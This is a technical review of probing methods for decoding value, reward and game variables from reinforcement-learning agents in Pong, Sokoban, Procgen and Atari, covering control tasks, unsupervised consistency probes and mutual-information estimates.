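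*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task's random labels dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and a low figure may mean only that individual words are hard to recognise from the activations.

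*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort needed to extract the information.

Control tasks are also harder to set up when inputs do not repeat. Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Games played from pixels pose a similar difficulty. In Pong, the same screen rarely occurs twice, so a researcher would have to assign the random labels to something coarser, such as the region of the screen that contains the ball.

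### When a nonlinear probe helps

A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses. In the corridor with its goal in the middle, a linear probe on the agent's position had an R² of 0. A probe with two hidden units can turn the position into distance from the goal, which raises the R² to 0.996. But the probe does that conversion, so the result isn't evidence that the network does.

This problem gets worse with larger probes. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all the input's information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. At the extreme, a large enough probe trained on the pixels of a chessboard would become a chess engine. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data.

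Hewitt and Liang also saw signs that a probe was combining features itself. Their nonlinear probe often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suspect that it combined separate evidence of a plural ending and of a proper name into a distinction that ELMo may not make. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Nonlinear probes were more accurate on a harder task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe reached 92.8% and the simpler one 91.0%. Some information about these links may therefore be present in a form that simple probes cannot extract. But selectivity was low for both, at 3.0 and 7.9, so the gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to the network.

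A nonlinear probe is most useful for checking a negative result. Allchin trained agents on 153 state machines, and for 106 of them the linear probe's average recovery was below 0.5. The agents might have encoded the state in a form that a linear probe could not decode. But a probe with one hidden layer also fell below 0.5 for 103 of the 106, so that explanation is unlikely for most of them. For a positive result, it is safer to start with a linear probe and to run any nonlinear probe on the raw observation and on random labels as well.

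### Limits shared by all probes

Belinkov's review lists problems that better baselines reduce but do not remove. One is that a score such as 87.8 cannot be judged high or low without knowing what score was achievable. A separate model trained to predict the property directly from the input can provide an upper bound. For value, this would be a new value network trained on the observations. If it reaches an R² of 0.6 against observed returns, a probe that reaches 0.55 has recovered most of what is predictable. Scores also depend on the data used for probing, so comparisons between layers or networks are safer than absolute claims.

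A probe can also find only what the researcher has chosen to look for. An actor might represent both the number of boxes left to place and the chance of getting stuck, and a value probe would combine them into one prediction without showing that they were separate. Probing for several quantities and comparing the scores can help, but only if those quantities don't always rise and fall together in the data.

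The most serious limit is that the score does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, because the probe and the network are trained separately. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and others, who trained language networks on data in which one property was the same in every example and therefore useless for the task. Probes could still predict that property from the networks' activations. An actor's layers could likewise hold information about future reward that has no effect on its actions.

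## State value decoded from agents that play Pong and Sokoban

Dumas and colleagues probed for state value in an agent whose actor had its own network, while Taufeeque and colleagues probed an agent whose actor and critic share almost every layer. Both teams' probes could predict the critic's output, but neither result shows that an actor estimates value to choose its actions.

### The Pong agents

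Dumas and colleagues trained agents with PPO to play Pong against each other. Each agent first played against itself, and later against a random mix of itself and its earlier versions. Some agents used one convolutional network (a network that slides small filters over an image) for both actor and critic, and others used two. The team mostly studied the most capable agent with two networks and did not get to the agents with a shared network. With separate networks, any information about state value in the actor's layers would have come from learning to act.

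As a baseline, the team trained a supervised probe on each layer to predict the critic's output for the same screen. These probes recovered value from the actor as well as from the critic. But the critic's output barely changed until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could predict it from the ball's position, which an actor has to track to play.

### Searching without labels

The team's other probe did not need the critic. It followed Hänni's idea of writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then searching the activations for a quantity that satisfies them. If nobody knows what values a network assigns to outcomes, there are no labels to train on, but the relations between those values may still be known.

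The model for this approach was contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for language models from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). A linear probe then gives each version a probability p of being true. Training minimises

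$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, but the "min" term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Across five language models and ten datasets, the probe, trained without labels, answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe on its activations stayed above 80%. The method is attractive for policy networks because it can recover information missing from a model's output.

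Pong has a natural counterpart to "Yes" and "No", because it is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the value of a position is f(s) for one player, it should be −f(s′) for the other, where s′ is the same moment from the other player's point of view. Dumas and colleagues let two agents play, recorded every time step from both points of view, and passed both through the network. They trained the probe f, whose outputs should lie between −1 and 1, to minimise

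$$L_\alpha = \left(f(s) + f(s')\right)^2 + \alpha\left[\left(1 - |f(s)|\right)^2 + \left(1 - |f(s')|\right)^2\right]$$

The left term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two players' values cancel. The bracketed term is the informative loss, which stops the probe from outputting 0 for every position. The weight α sets the balance between them.

The consistency loss assumes that the network's values for a position seen from the two sides of the table sum to 0. This may not hold for an agent that usually beats its training opponents. If the agent wins 60% of points, a neutral position is worth about +0.2 to it, counting +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The network would assign the same +0.2 to the neutral position seen from the other side, so the values would sum to 0.4. Some such optimism is plausible because the agent's training partners included its own earlier versions.

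### Why the probe found the ball

In the critic's network, the unsupervised probe found directions that behaved like value, but only in late layers and with particular choices of the informative loss. In the actor's network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α made little difference. The team had also probed the middle layers, where a reader of its write-up suggested value might be represented, and found that the ball's side was very prominent there.

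The loss itself favours this outcome. The table gives the loss for several possible probe outputs, with α set to 1 and a position's value measured as the undiscounted expected result of the current point.

| Probe output | Player 1's view | Player 2's view | Consistency | Informative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| True value, player 1 wins 60% of the time | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
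| True value, ball already past player 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball's side, ball in player 2's half | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ball's side has a loss of exactly 0 in every position and for any α, because it is always +1 for one player and −1 for the other. True value has a positive loss whenever the point is undecided. So even if an actor represented value perfectly, the ball's side would have a lower loss, as long as a probe could read it from the same layer.

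Dumas and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model might not be learning a true value function. That doesn't follow, because the probe would have found the ball's side whether or not the model was learning one. The probe probably succeeded in the critic's late layers because the critic's loss trains those layers to produce value, which may have left less information about the ball's side for the probe to find.

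CCS has the same weakness in language models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reproduces that property and achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show which property training will find, so they also ran experiments. In one, they ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%), while many of them could tell the two words apart perfectly. In another, the probes learned the stated opinion of a character called Alice instead of the sentiment of the review.

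Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most. Dumas and colleagues had wondered whether other unsupervised methods that use pairs would do better in Pong. If those methods also pick the most prominent difference within each pair, they would probably find the ball too.

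Normalisation is one possible remedy. Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not just detect the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after this step may still not be the one the researcher wants. In Pong, the equivalent would be to group positions by the ball's side and subtract each group's average. The remaining differences would include whether the paddle is in position to return the ball, which affects the value but not the ball's side. Dumas and colleagues tried something similar but did not test it thoroughly. The method also requires knowing in advance which features to remove, which Dumas and colleagues expect to be hard in richer games without some supervision.

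Even a successful unsupervised probe might output the opponent's value, because if f has a low loss, so does −f. Comparing its output with the winner of a few points would show which sign is correct.

Dumas and colleagues published the work as an initial exploration. They judged the probes by watching videos of their output during play and computed no score, so there is no R² to compare with other studies. They suggested repeating the work in a game where the critic's estimates change throughout play. A reader proposed an easier test, which was to edit the screen so that the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. As the gap grows, the output of a probe that tracks value should indicate a worse position, while the output of one that tracks the ball's side should not change. The team agreed that this would be a good addition.

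### A proposal for games with one player

The consistency loss needs an opponent, so it does not apply to a maze or to most Atari games. Dumas and colleagues got only as far as two-player games, but they published team member Robert Klassert's design for single-player ones. It starts with simple grid worlds and a near-optimal policy, then moves on to games such as Breakout.

The researcher makes several noisy copies of the policy, lets the original and the copies play, and records activations and rewards. Each policy gets its own linear probe, and a tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. Training combines some of the four terms below, where v is the probe on the original policy, v_i is the probe on noisy copy i, and u_i is an extra learned function.

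| Term | Quantity to square at each step | Uses real rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | v(s_t) − r_t − γv(s_{t+1}) | Yes |
| Return | v(s_t) − G_t | Yes |
| Variance (to maximise) | v(s_t) − mean of v | No |
| Noisy copies | v(s_t) − v_i(s_t) − u_i(s_t)² | No |

The Bellman error is the one-step error δ from actor-critic training with its sign reversed. On the last step of an episode, the next-state term drops out. When nothing is random, correct values give zero error. For example, the value three steps from the corridor's goal is 0.81, which equals the discount of 0.9 times the next state's value of 0.9. But a probe that always outputs 0 also gets a fairly low error. On a five-step walk to the goal, its Bellman error is nonzero only on the last step, so the mean squared error is 0.2. On a fifty-step walk, it is only 0.02. The variance term penalises constant outputs, but on its own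 it would push the outputs toward −1 and 1, as the informative loss did in Pong.

Randomness causes a further problem for the Bellman error. Even with correct values, the coin-flipping agent's error three steps from the goal is about +0.107 or −0.107. The errors average to zero but their squares do not, so a probe can lower its loss by predicting values for neighbouring states that are closer together than the true values. The noisy copies would add randomness and make this worse. The return term avoids the problem because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average return. Klassert's notes suggest that the return term might also be more stable, because it does not depend on the probe's own next prediction.

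The term for noisy copies uses the fact that a near-optimal policy should do at least as well as a noisy version of itself. The square u_i² can't be negative, so the term can reach zero only where v is at least as large as v_i. If the coin-flipper is treated as a very noisy copy, the values three steps from the goal are 0.81 for the original and 0.298 for the copy, and u_i² equals the difference, 0.512. The requirement is weak because a probe could satisfy it by giving every state 1 for the original and 0 for the copy. It can also fail for a flawed policy, since an agent that gets stuck against a wall may do better with some noise.

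Klassert planned to test the probes by comparing their predictions with actual returns on new episodes. In games with few actions, he also proposed using the decoded values to choose moves and checking whether those moves matched the policy's. In the corridor, moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest decoded value would reproduce perfect play, but a probe that decoded only the distance to the goal would also pass this test.

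A reader objected that using the real reward is "cheating", because it is hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen. If an agent has learned to pursue something other than the reward, a probe trained on real returns will learn whatever predicts the reward, which might differ from the agent's own estimate. The variance and noisy-copy terms avoid this objection, but together they constrain the probe only weakly. The project ended before the team could try the design.

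### The Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries activations from one time step to the next. It has three convolutional layers and runs them three times before each move. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

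On hard levels, the R² of the value probes was at least 0.977 for whole layers and 0.952 for averages over the board, but at most 0.792 for single squares.

High probe scores are unsurprising here because the critic's loss trains the trunk, which the actor and critic share almost to the end. The recurrent layers feed a single layer of 256 units, and the actor's and critic's outputs are each a weighted sum of those units plus a constant. A linear probe on the 256 units could therefore reproduce the critic's output exactly, with an R² of 1. The probed recurrent layers come just before this layer. The last recurrent layer's output also feeds back into the first, so value information can reach every layer.

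The team's explanation was that the probes probably counted the squares the network marks as the agent's route, and a short calculation shows how much such a count can explain. Suppose one box remains and the agent will finish in n steps. It pays 0.1 on each step and collects 1 + 10 on the last, so with a discount of 0.97 the value is

$$V(n) = 11 \times 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.97^k \approx 14.67 \times 0.97^{\,n} - 3.33$$

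This is 10.9 one step from the end, 4.6 at twenty steps and 1.0 at forty. If every n from 1 to 40 is equally common, a linear probe given only n reaches an R² of about 0.98, within the range the team measured for whole layers.

Averaging a layer over the board preserves the number of squares marked as part of the route. If marked squares have an activation of 1 and the others have 0, the average over the board's 100 squares is 0.2 for a route of 20 squares and 0.4 for a route of 40. A single square's activation indicates only whether the route passes through that square. This fits the lower scores of the single-square probes, although those scores would be even lower if each square held no other information. Some information about the whole board may reach each square because the network sends a mix of each layer's average and maximum activations back to all squares at the next step.

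The count probably doesn't explain everything, though. When the agent has made a level unsolvable, there may be no route left to mark, so a probe that used only the count would predict a value of about 10, as if the level were almost finished. If 60 steps remain before the time limit and the agent places no more boxes, the true value is about −2.8. The agent fails nearly a quarter of medium levels, so the hard levels used for probing almost certainly included such positions. To score so high, the probes probably combined the count with other signs, such as how many boxes were already in place.

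### Comparing plans without estimating their value

A network that searches by comparing plans, as Hänni described, should hold a value for each plan. If the agent could finish a level in twenty steps by one route or forty by another, those values would be about 4.6 and 1.0. Taufeeque and colleagues checked by eye whether the single-square probe predicted different values for different plans, and found no such pattern.

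Partly for this reason, they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The probe was not well suited to finding separate values, because every square had the same training label, the critic's estimate for the whole board, which teaches the probe to ignore differences between routes. A more direct test would force the agent along each route, record the return, and use the return as the label for the squares on that route.

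The team later found that the network compares plans by the strength of their activations, not by their value (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They inspected its 96 channels, each of which holds one activation per square, and found 59 that represent planned movements. A high activation in one of these channels means that the box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths for a box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

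These activations act somewhat like action values, since they score each direction at each square and the network favors the direction with the higher score. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not decrease with path length, as a discounted value with a penalty per step would. The network usually takes the shorter path because paths grow by only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first and then suppress the longer one.

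The team tested this on a level with two paths from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set the network's starting activations so that each path was already drawn except for its last two squares, which removed the short path's head start. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. Counting only the pushes, and with no other box left to place, the formula above gives about 6.5 for the longer path and 8.5 for the shorter, so a network that compared returns would have taken the shorter path both times. The team ran this test on only one level, but they found similar channels and competition between paths in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

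The 2025 paper suggests that the critic probably computes its output by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the actor uses the same activations to follow whichever path is stronger. A probe on the shared layers can then decode value almost perfectly even though the actor doesn't use value to choose between paths.

### An actor without a critic

Garcin and colleagues found that when the actor and critic are separate networks, the actor tends to specialise in information relevant to action and the critic in value. Testing whether such an actor still contains information about value therefore requires a better probe target than the one used in Pong.

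A later study, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), probed language models for value without using a critic's output. The models answer questions and earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a question is the chance that the model answers it correctly. For each question, the study sampled several answers and trained a linear probe on the model's activations for one answer to predict the average reward of the others. If five of eight answers are correct, the target is 4/7 for each correct answer and 5/7 for each wrong one. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the probe from scoring well just by judging whether that answer is right.

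Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the language model, trained on the same answers. They tested four models of up to 120 billion parameters on tasks such as mathematics, coding and tool use. The probe predicted the average reward of eight answers about as well as the critic did, and often better. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it also received activations from the model's written reasoning and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each word.

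They then used the probe instead of a critic during training, predicting the baseline for one answer from the activations behind another answer to the same question. Training was more stable than with DAPO, a leading method that uses a group-average baseline, and the resulting models performed better. The decoded value was therefore accurate enough to serve as a baseline in training.

Unlike a Pong actor, a language model learns from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, so its estimate of how hard a question is may come from that text and not from learning to earn rewards. Choi and colleagues also did not edit the activations to test whether the model's answers depend on the value that the probe decodes.

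## How much value information an actor holds when the critic is separate

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on the Procgen games, some with a network shared by the actor and critic and some with separate networks. They estimated the mutual information between the activations and the return each agent went on to collect, without fitting probes. This measure includes all the information the activations contain about the return, even in forms that the next layer may be unable to use.

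### Measuring information without a probe

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, gives the example of the day of the week and the time of breakfast. People tend to eat later at weekends, so knowing the day narrows down the time. For two quantities X and Y,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

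The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin flip carries ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

Mutual information can be high even when a linear probe fails, as in the corridor with its goal in the middle. If the network's only activation is the agent's position, from −5 to +5, a linear probe for value gets an R² of 0. But the position determines the value, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, which is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, when the five values are equally common. It would also be 1.61 nats if the activation were the value itself.

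*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though nobody without the key can use them. It proposes counting only the information that a chosen family of models can extract. This quantity equals mutual information when the family is unrestricted, and R² under certain restrictions.

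*Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, because layers cannot add information to their input. A useful representation makes information easier to extract. A layer that only copied the pixels would get the highest possible mutual information score, even though it made nothing easier to extract.

Nobody can list the probabilities in the formula for a real network, so Garcin and colleagues used an estimator from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, which works from distances between samples. Take one time step from the agent's play and find its third-nearest neighbour among the other sampled steps, where two steps are near only if both their activations and their returns are close. Then count how many steps lie within that distance when only the activations matter (n_z), and how many when only the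 returns matter (n_g). If the activations reveal the return, steps with similar activations also have similar returns, and the counts stay small. If the two are unrelated, many steps match on one and not on the other. With N sampled steps and k = 3 for the third neighbour, the estimate is

$$I \approx \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \left\langle \psi(n_z + 1) + \psi(n_g + 1) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all steps, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With 4,096 steps, the estimate is about 0 nats when both counts are 101 and about 0.73 nats when both are 70.

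Ross's version handles categories, such as which level the agent is playing. For each step, it finds the third-nearest step with the same label and counts all the steps within that distance, whatever their label. The more of these steps have other labels, the less information the activations contain about the label.

After training, Garcin and colleagues collected 65,536 time steps from each Procgen agent and sampled 4,096 of them. They left out unfinished episodes, whose return was not yet known, and used the observed return rather than the critic's output.

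### What an actor and a critic each need

Garcin and colleagues analysed an invented task, in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, to predict what the measurements should show. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting, which it then accepts or rejects. A correct decision earns more than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or after the last part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of their parts.

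They call a representation optimal if an output layer on top of it can reach the lowest possible loss and no representation with fewer distinct states can do so. The actor needs only two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs one state for each possible value. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and the discount is 0.9. A perfect inspector earns 1 on every remaining part, so the value depends only on how many parts remain.

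| Parts remaining | Current part | Best action (actor's state) | Value (critic's state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Accept | 2.71 |
| 3 | Defective | Reject | 2.71 |
| 2 | Good | Accept | 1.9 |
| 2 | Defective | Reject | 1.9 |

The critic's state is the same for a good part and a defective one, so an actor that received only this state could not tell them apart. Garcin and colleagues conclude that its best policy would be to reject everything, which keeps the episode going. This holds only if defects are common enough. If one part in ten is defective and three parts remain, accepting everything earns 2.22 on average and rejecting everything earns 0.27. Both are less than the 2.71 the agent would earn by judging every part correctly.

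Garcin and colleagues argue that a shared trunk generally cannot be optimal for both the actor and the critic. This follows from their requirement that the representation be as small as possible. A trunk with a separate state for each row of the table would let both output layers produce the correct outputs, but it would be larger than either one needs.

The example leads to several predictions. The agent's action can be inferred from two consecutive actor states, but one actor state contains no information about the next, because the next part may be good or defective regardless. The critic's states are 2.71, 1.9 and 1 whatever the parts are like, so each one can be used to predict the next, but the action can't be inferred from them. The critic's states also contain more information about the level, because only levels with many parts have high values. If defects are equally likely throughout,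 the actor's states contain no information about value.

Garcin and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the return an agent loses on unseen levels. The limit rises with the actor's information about which training level it is in, and level-specific value information adds to that information. In the Ninja example from Raileanu and Fergus, a black background that predicts a short level would be information of this kind.

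### What separate networks held on Procgen

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game with PPO, PPG and DCPG (a close variant of PPG from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They measured the activations that feed the output heads. For PPO, the table shows how the measurements change when separate networks replace a shared trunk.

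| What the activations reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Return | +37% | +41% |
| Activations at the next step | −96% | +324% |
| Action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The last three rows match the assembly line. The actor's activations carry almost no information about its next activations, while the critic's carry far more than a shared trunk's do. The actor's activations are better for identifying the action, and the critic's for identifying the level. The first row does not match, because the actor gained nearly as much information about return as the critic did.

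The mutual information estimates for return were roughly 0.3 to 0.75 nats across the three algorithms. Kraskov and colleagues give the mutual information between two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation r as −½ ln(1 − r²). By this formula, 0.3 nats corresponds to an R² of 0.45 and 0.75 nats to an R² of 0.78. Returns in Procgen are not Gaussian, so the conversion is only a rough guide, and a linear probe could score much lower.

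The actor's results in the first two rows are also hard to reconcile. These experiments used a discount of 0.999, so the return barely changes from one step to the next unless the agent collects a reward. If the activations at both steps carry information about the return, they should normally carry information about each other. The estimator may have missed some of this shared information, because it is harder to estimate between two long lists of activations than between one list and a single number. But it found a lot of shared information between consecutive activations in the critic, so consecutive activations in the actor must at least share much less.

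### Two explanations for the actor's extra information

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic's loss does not train the actor. Even so, the separate actor held more information about return than a shared trunk trained with the critic's loss.

The increase is unexplained, but it is not surprising that the actor holds some value information. PPO's loss does not favor a small representation, so an actor can keep information it does not use. The action can also reveal the return. At the fork, with the left reward between 1 and 20 steps away, the distance gives 2.01 nats of information about the value, and the choice of left or right alone gives 0.69.

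Garcin and colleagues considered two ways in which the critic, acting through the advantage estimates, could have increased the return information in the actor. In the first, data collection, the critic may steer the policy toward states whose observations reveal more about the return, so the actor holds more return information only because its input contains more. In the second, knowledge transfer, training on the critic's advantages teaches the actor to extract more return information from the same observations.

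In the corridor, the policy can change how much information an observation carries about return. The current cell explains only 30% of the variation in observed return for the coin-flipping agent, but the starting cell determines the return exactly for an agent that always walks straight to the goal. Both agents observe the same five cells, so this difference comes from their policies rather than from how well a network processes the observations.

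Garcin and colleagues tested the critic's influence by giving it extra training objectives. One was MICo, which arranges a network's activations so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. When they added MICo to the critic alone, the screens that the agent visited carried more information about return in most cases. Training the critic to predict the game's dynamics, by contrast, made the action easier to infer from consecutive screens. The screens' information about the level hardly changed, which makes sense because the policy does not choose its level. Agents whose screens changed in these ways generally scored lower, so better play does not explain the changes.

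Garcin and colleagues attribute the critic's influence on the actor to its role as a baseline. But a baseline that depends only on the current state does not change the actor's average update, so the influence more likely comes from the critic's estimates for later states, which are also used to calculate the advantage.

### Extracted and available information

To separate the two explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the actor's activations Z by the information in the observations O. With G for the return, their compression efficiency is

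$$C = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;G)}{I(O;G)},\ 1\right)$$

The ratio of the actor's return information to the information available in the screens would rise if the actor extracted a larger share, but would stay about the same if the screens became more informative and the actor's information grew in proportion. Suppose the actor of a shared network holds 0.40 of the 0.45 nats available, and the separate actor holds 0.55 of 0.61. The actor's information has risen by 37.5%, but the ratio has only moved from 89% to 90%.

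The measured ratios for PPO were almost the same as in this example. The table gives these ratios for all three algorithms, along with the corresponding ratios for information about the level.

| Algorithm | Return, shared | Return, separate | Level, shared | Level, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89.3% | 90.1% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| PPG | 85.9% | 94.1% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | 95.4% | 92.3% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

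If these estimates are right, transfer alone could not have produced PPO's increase. An actor that went from extracting 89.3% of the available return information to extracting all of it would gain only 12%, not 37%, so most of the gain must have come from the screens. Garcin and colleagues say the result appears to disprove knowledge transfer in PPO, but a modest amount of transfer is still possible because the standard errors of the two PPO figures are 2 and 4 percentage points.

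With its own network, the actor also discarded more information about the level but kept the same share of the available information about return. This suggests that much of its return information did not depend on recognising particular levels.

The denominator is the least reliable number in the ratio. A Procgen screen has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that the estimator's bias shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the combined number of dimensions. With 4,096 samples, that factor is 0.016 for a pair of single numbers and 0.999 for a full screen and a return. Screens vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so the bias shrinks faster than this as samples are added, but still slowly. *Accurate Estimation of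 Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested the estimator on data with 500 dimensions and found it unreliable even when extrapolating to unlimited data.

The estimator's large errors are usually underestimates. Garcin and colleagues found that it sometimes estimated less information in the observations than in the activations computed from them, which is impossible, so they capped the ratio at 1. The true share that the actor extracts is therefore probably below 90%. The comparison between shared and separate networks is more reliable than the percentages, but only if the estimator errs by a similar amount on both agents' screens. That is uncertain, because the two agents must visit different screens for the data-collection explanation to hold.

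A more direct test would run both trained actors on the same screens, so that any difference in their activations would come from the networks. An actor with random weights would be a useful third comparison, since it might preserve much of the information in the screens without having learned anything.

The comparison also changed the number of training passes along with the architecture. PPO made three passes over each batch of data for both losses with a shared network, but one pass for the actor and nine for the critic with separate networks. Some of the 37% could come from this difference, since a critic that trains for longer gives different advantage estimates.

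### Training value into the actor

PPG transfers value information to the actor on purpose through its extra value head, a process called value distillation. After every 32 rounds of PPO training, an auxiliary phase makes six passes over all the data from those rounds with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_{\text{extra}}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}},\, \pi\right)\right]$$

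The second term penalizes changes to the action probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the size of the change, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

PPG performed almost as well with a single network as with two. In the single-network version, Cobbe and colleagues let the critic's loss change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. A shared PPG trunk therefore receives its value training in bursts, unlike a shared PPO trunk.

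Garcin and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio cannot be used to test for knowledge transfer from the advantages in PPG or DCPG, because the auxiliary phase transfers value directly. The separate PPG actor held 94.1% of the available return information and the shared version held 85.9%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The separate PPG actor held clearly more of the available information about the level than the separate PPO actor did, at 75.5% compared with 52.3%.

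Garcin and colleagues then varied how much data each auxiliary phase used. The actor's information about the level rose mainly because of the additional updates, whatever the amount of data. The agent's score and the actor's information about return rose only when the auxiliary phase used large and varied batches. Garcin and colleagues think varied data teaches the actor features that predict return on any level, while a small batch lets it predict return by recognising the level. They suspect that the benefit comes from learning features that hold across levels, and that it matters less whether those features predict value.

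Raileanu and Fergus proposed training the actor to predict advantages instead of values, partly because an advantage should depend less on how many steps remain. In tests by Garcin and colleagues, this did not remove return information from the actor. A separate PPO actor extracted 96.9% of the available return information with this objective and 90.1% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

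A linear probe on a PPG actor should find value easily. The extra value head and the policy share every layer except the last, which is linear, so the auxiliary loss trains the final hidden layer to encode value linearly. However, the probe may not find the value of the current policy. *DNA* (2022), which proposes a different way to distil value, points out that PPG's auxiliary phase trains on targets from all the preceding rounds. With 32 rounds, the head learns an average of the values of 32 successive policies.

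## Reward and reward proximity decoded from game-playing agents

Return is the sum of all future rewards, so predicting it may require information about events far ahead. Two related targets, the reward at the current step and the time until the next reward, require less of this information. Researchers have probed game-playing agents for both, and for the positions, scores and clocks that help determine them.

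### From immediate reward to return

With a discount of 0, the return is just the current reward r_t, so a probe for immediate reward is a value probe for an agent that ignores future rewards.

Reward proximity falls between immediate reward and return. If the next reward is k steps away, a natural label is γ^k, which is 1 when the reward arrives now and shrinks toward 0 as it gets farther away. Unlike immediate reward, this label depends on what happens after the current step, but not on the size of the next reward or any later rewards. The table compares the three targets with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

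| Rewards to come | Immediate reward | Proximity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now, then nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in five steps, then nothing | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 in five steps and on each of the nine steps after that | 0 | 0.59 | 3.85 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, proximity equals value because the only reward is 1 and ends the episode. Proximity and value differ in games where rewards vary in size or one reward follows another.

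### Game variables in Atari agents

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a benchmark that later studies have reused. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which store facts such as the ball's position or the time left. Using annotated source code, the team identified 308 such variables across 22 games. The 49 variables for scores, clocks, lives and similar displays are the closest to reward, although a score adds up past rewards, not the future rewards that determine value.

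Each probe was a linear classifier with 256 outputs, one for every value a byte can take. The team trained it on 35,000 frames, tested it on 10,000 others and scored it by F1. They dropped variables that hardly changed and made sure no test frame appeared in the training data.

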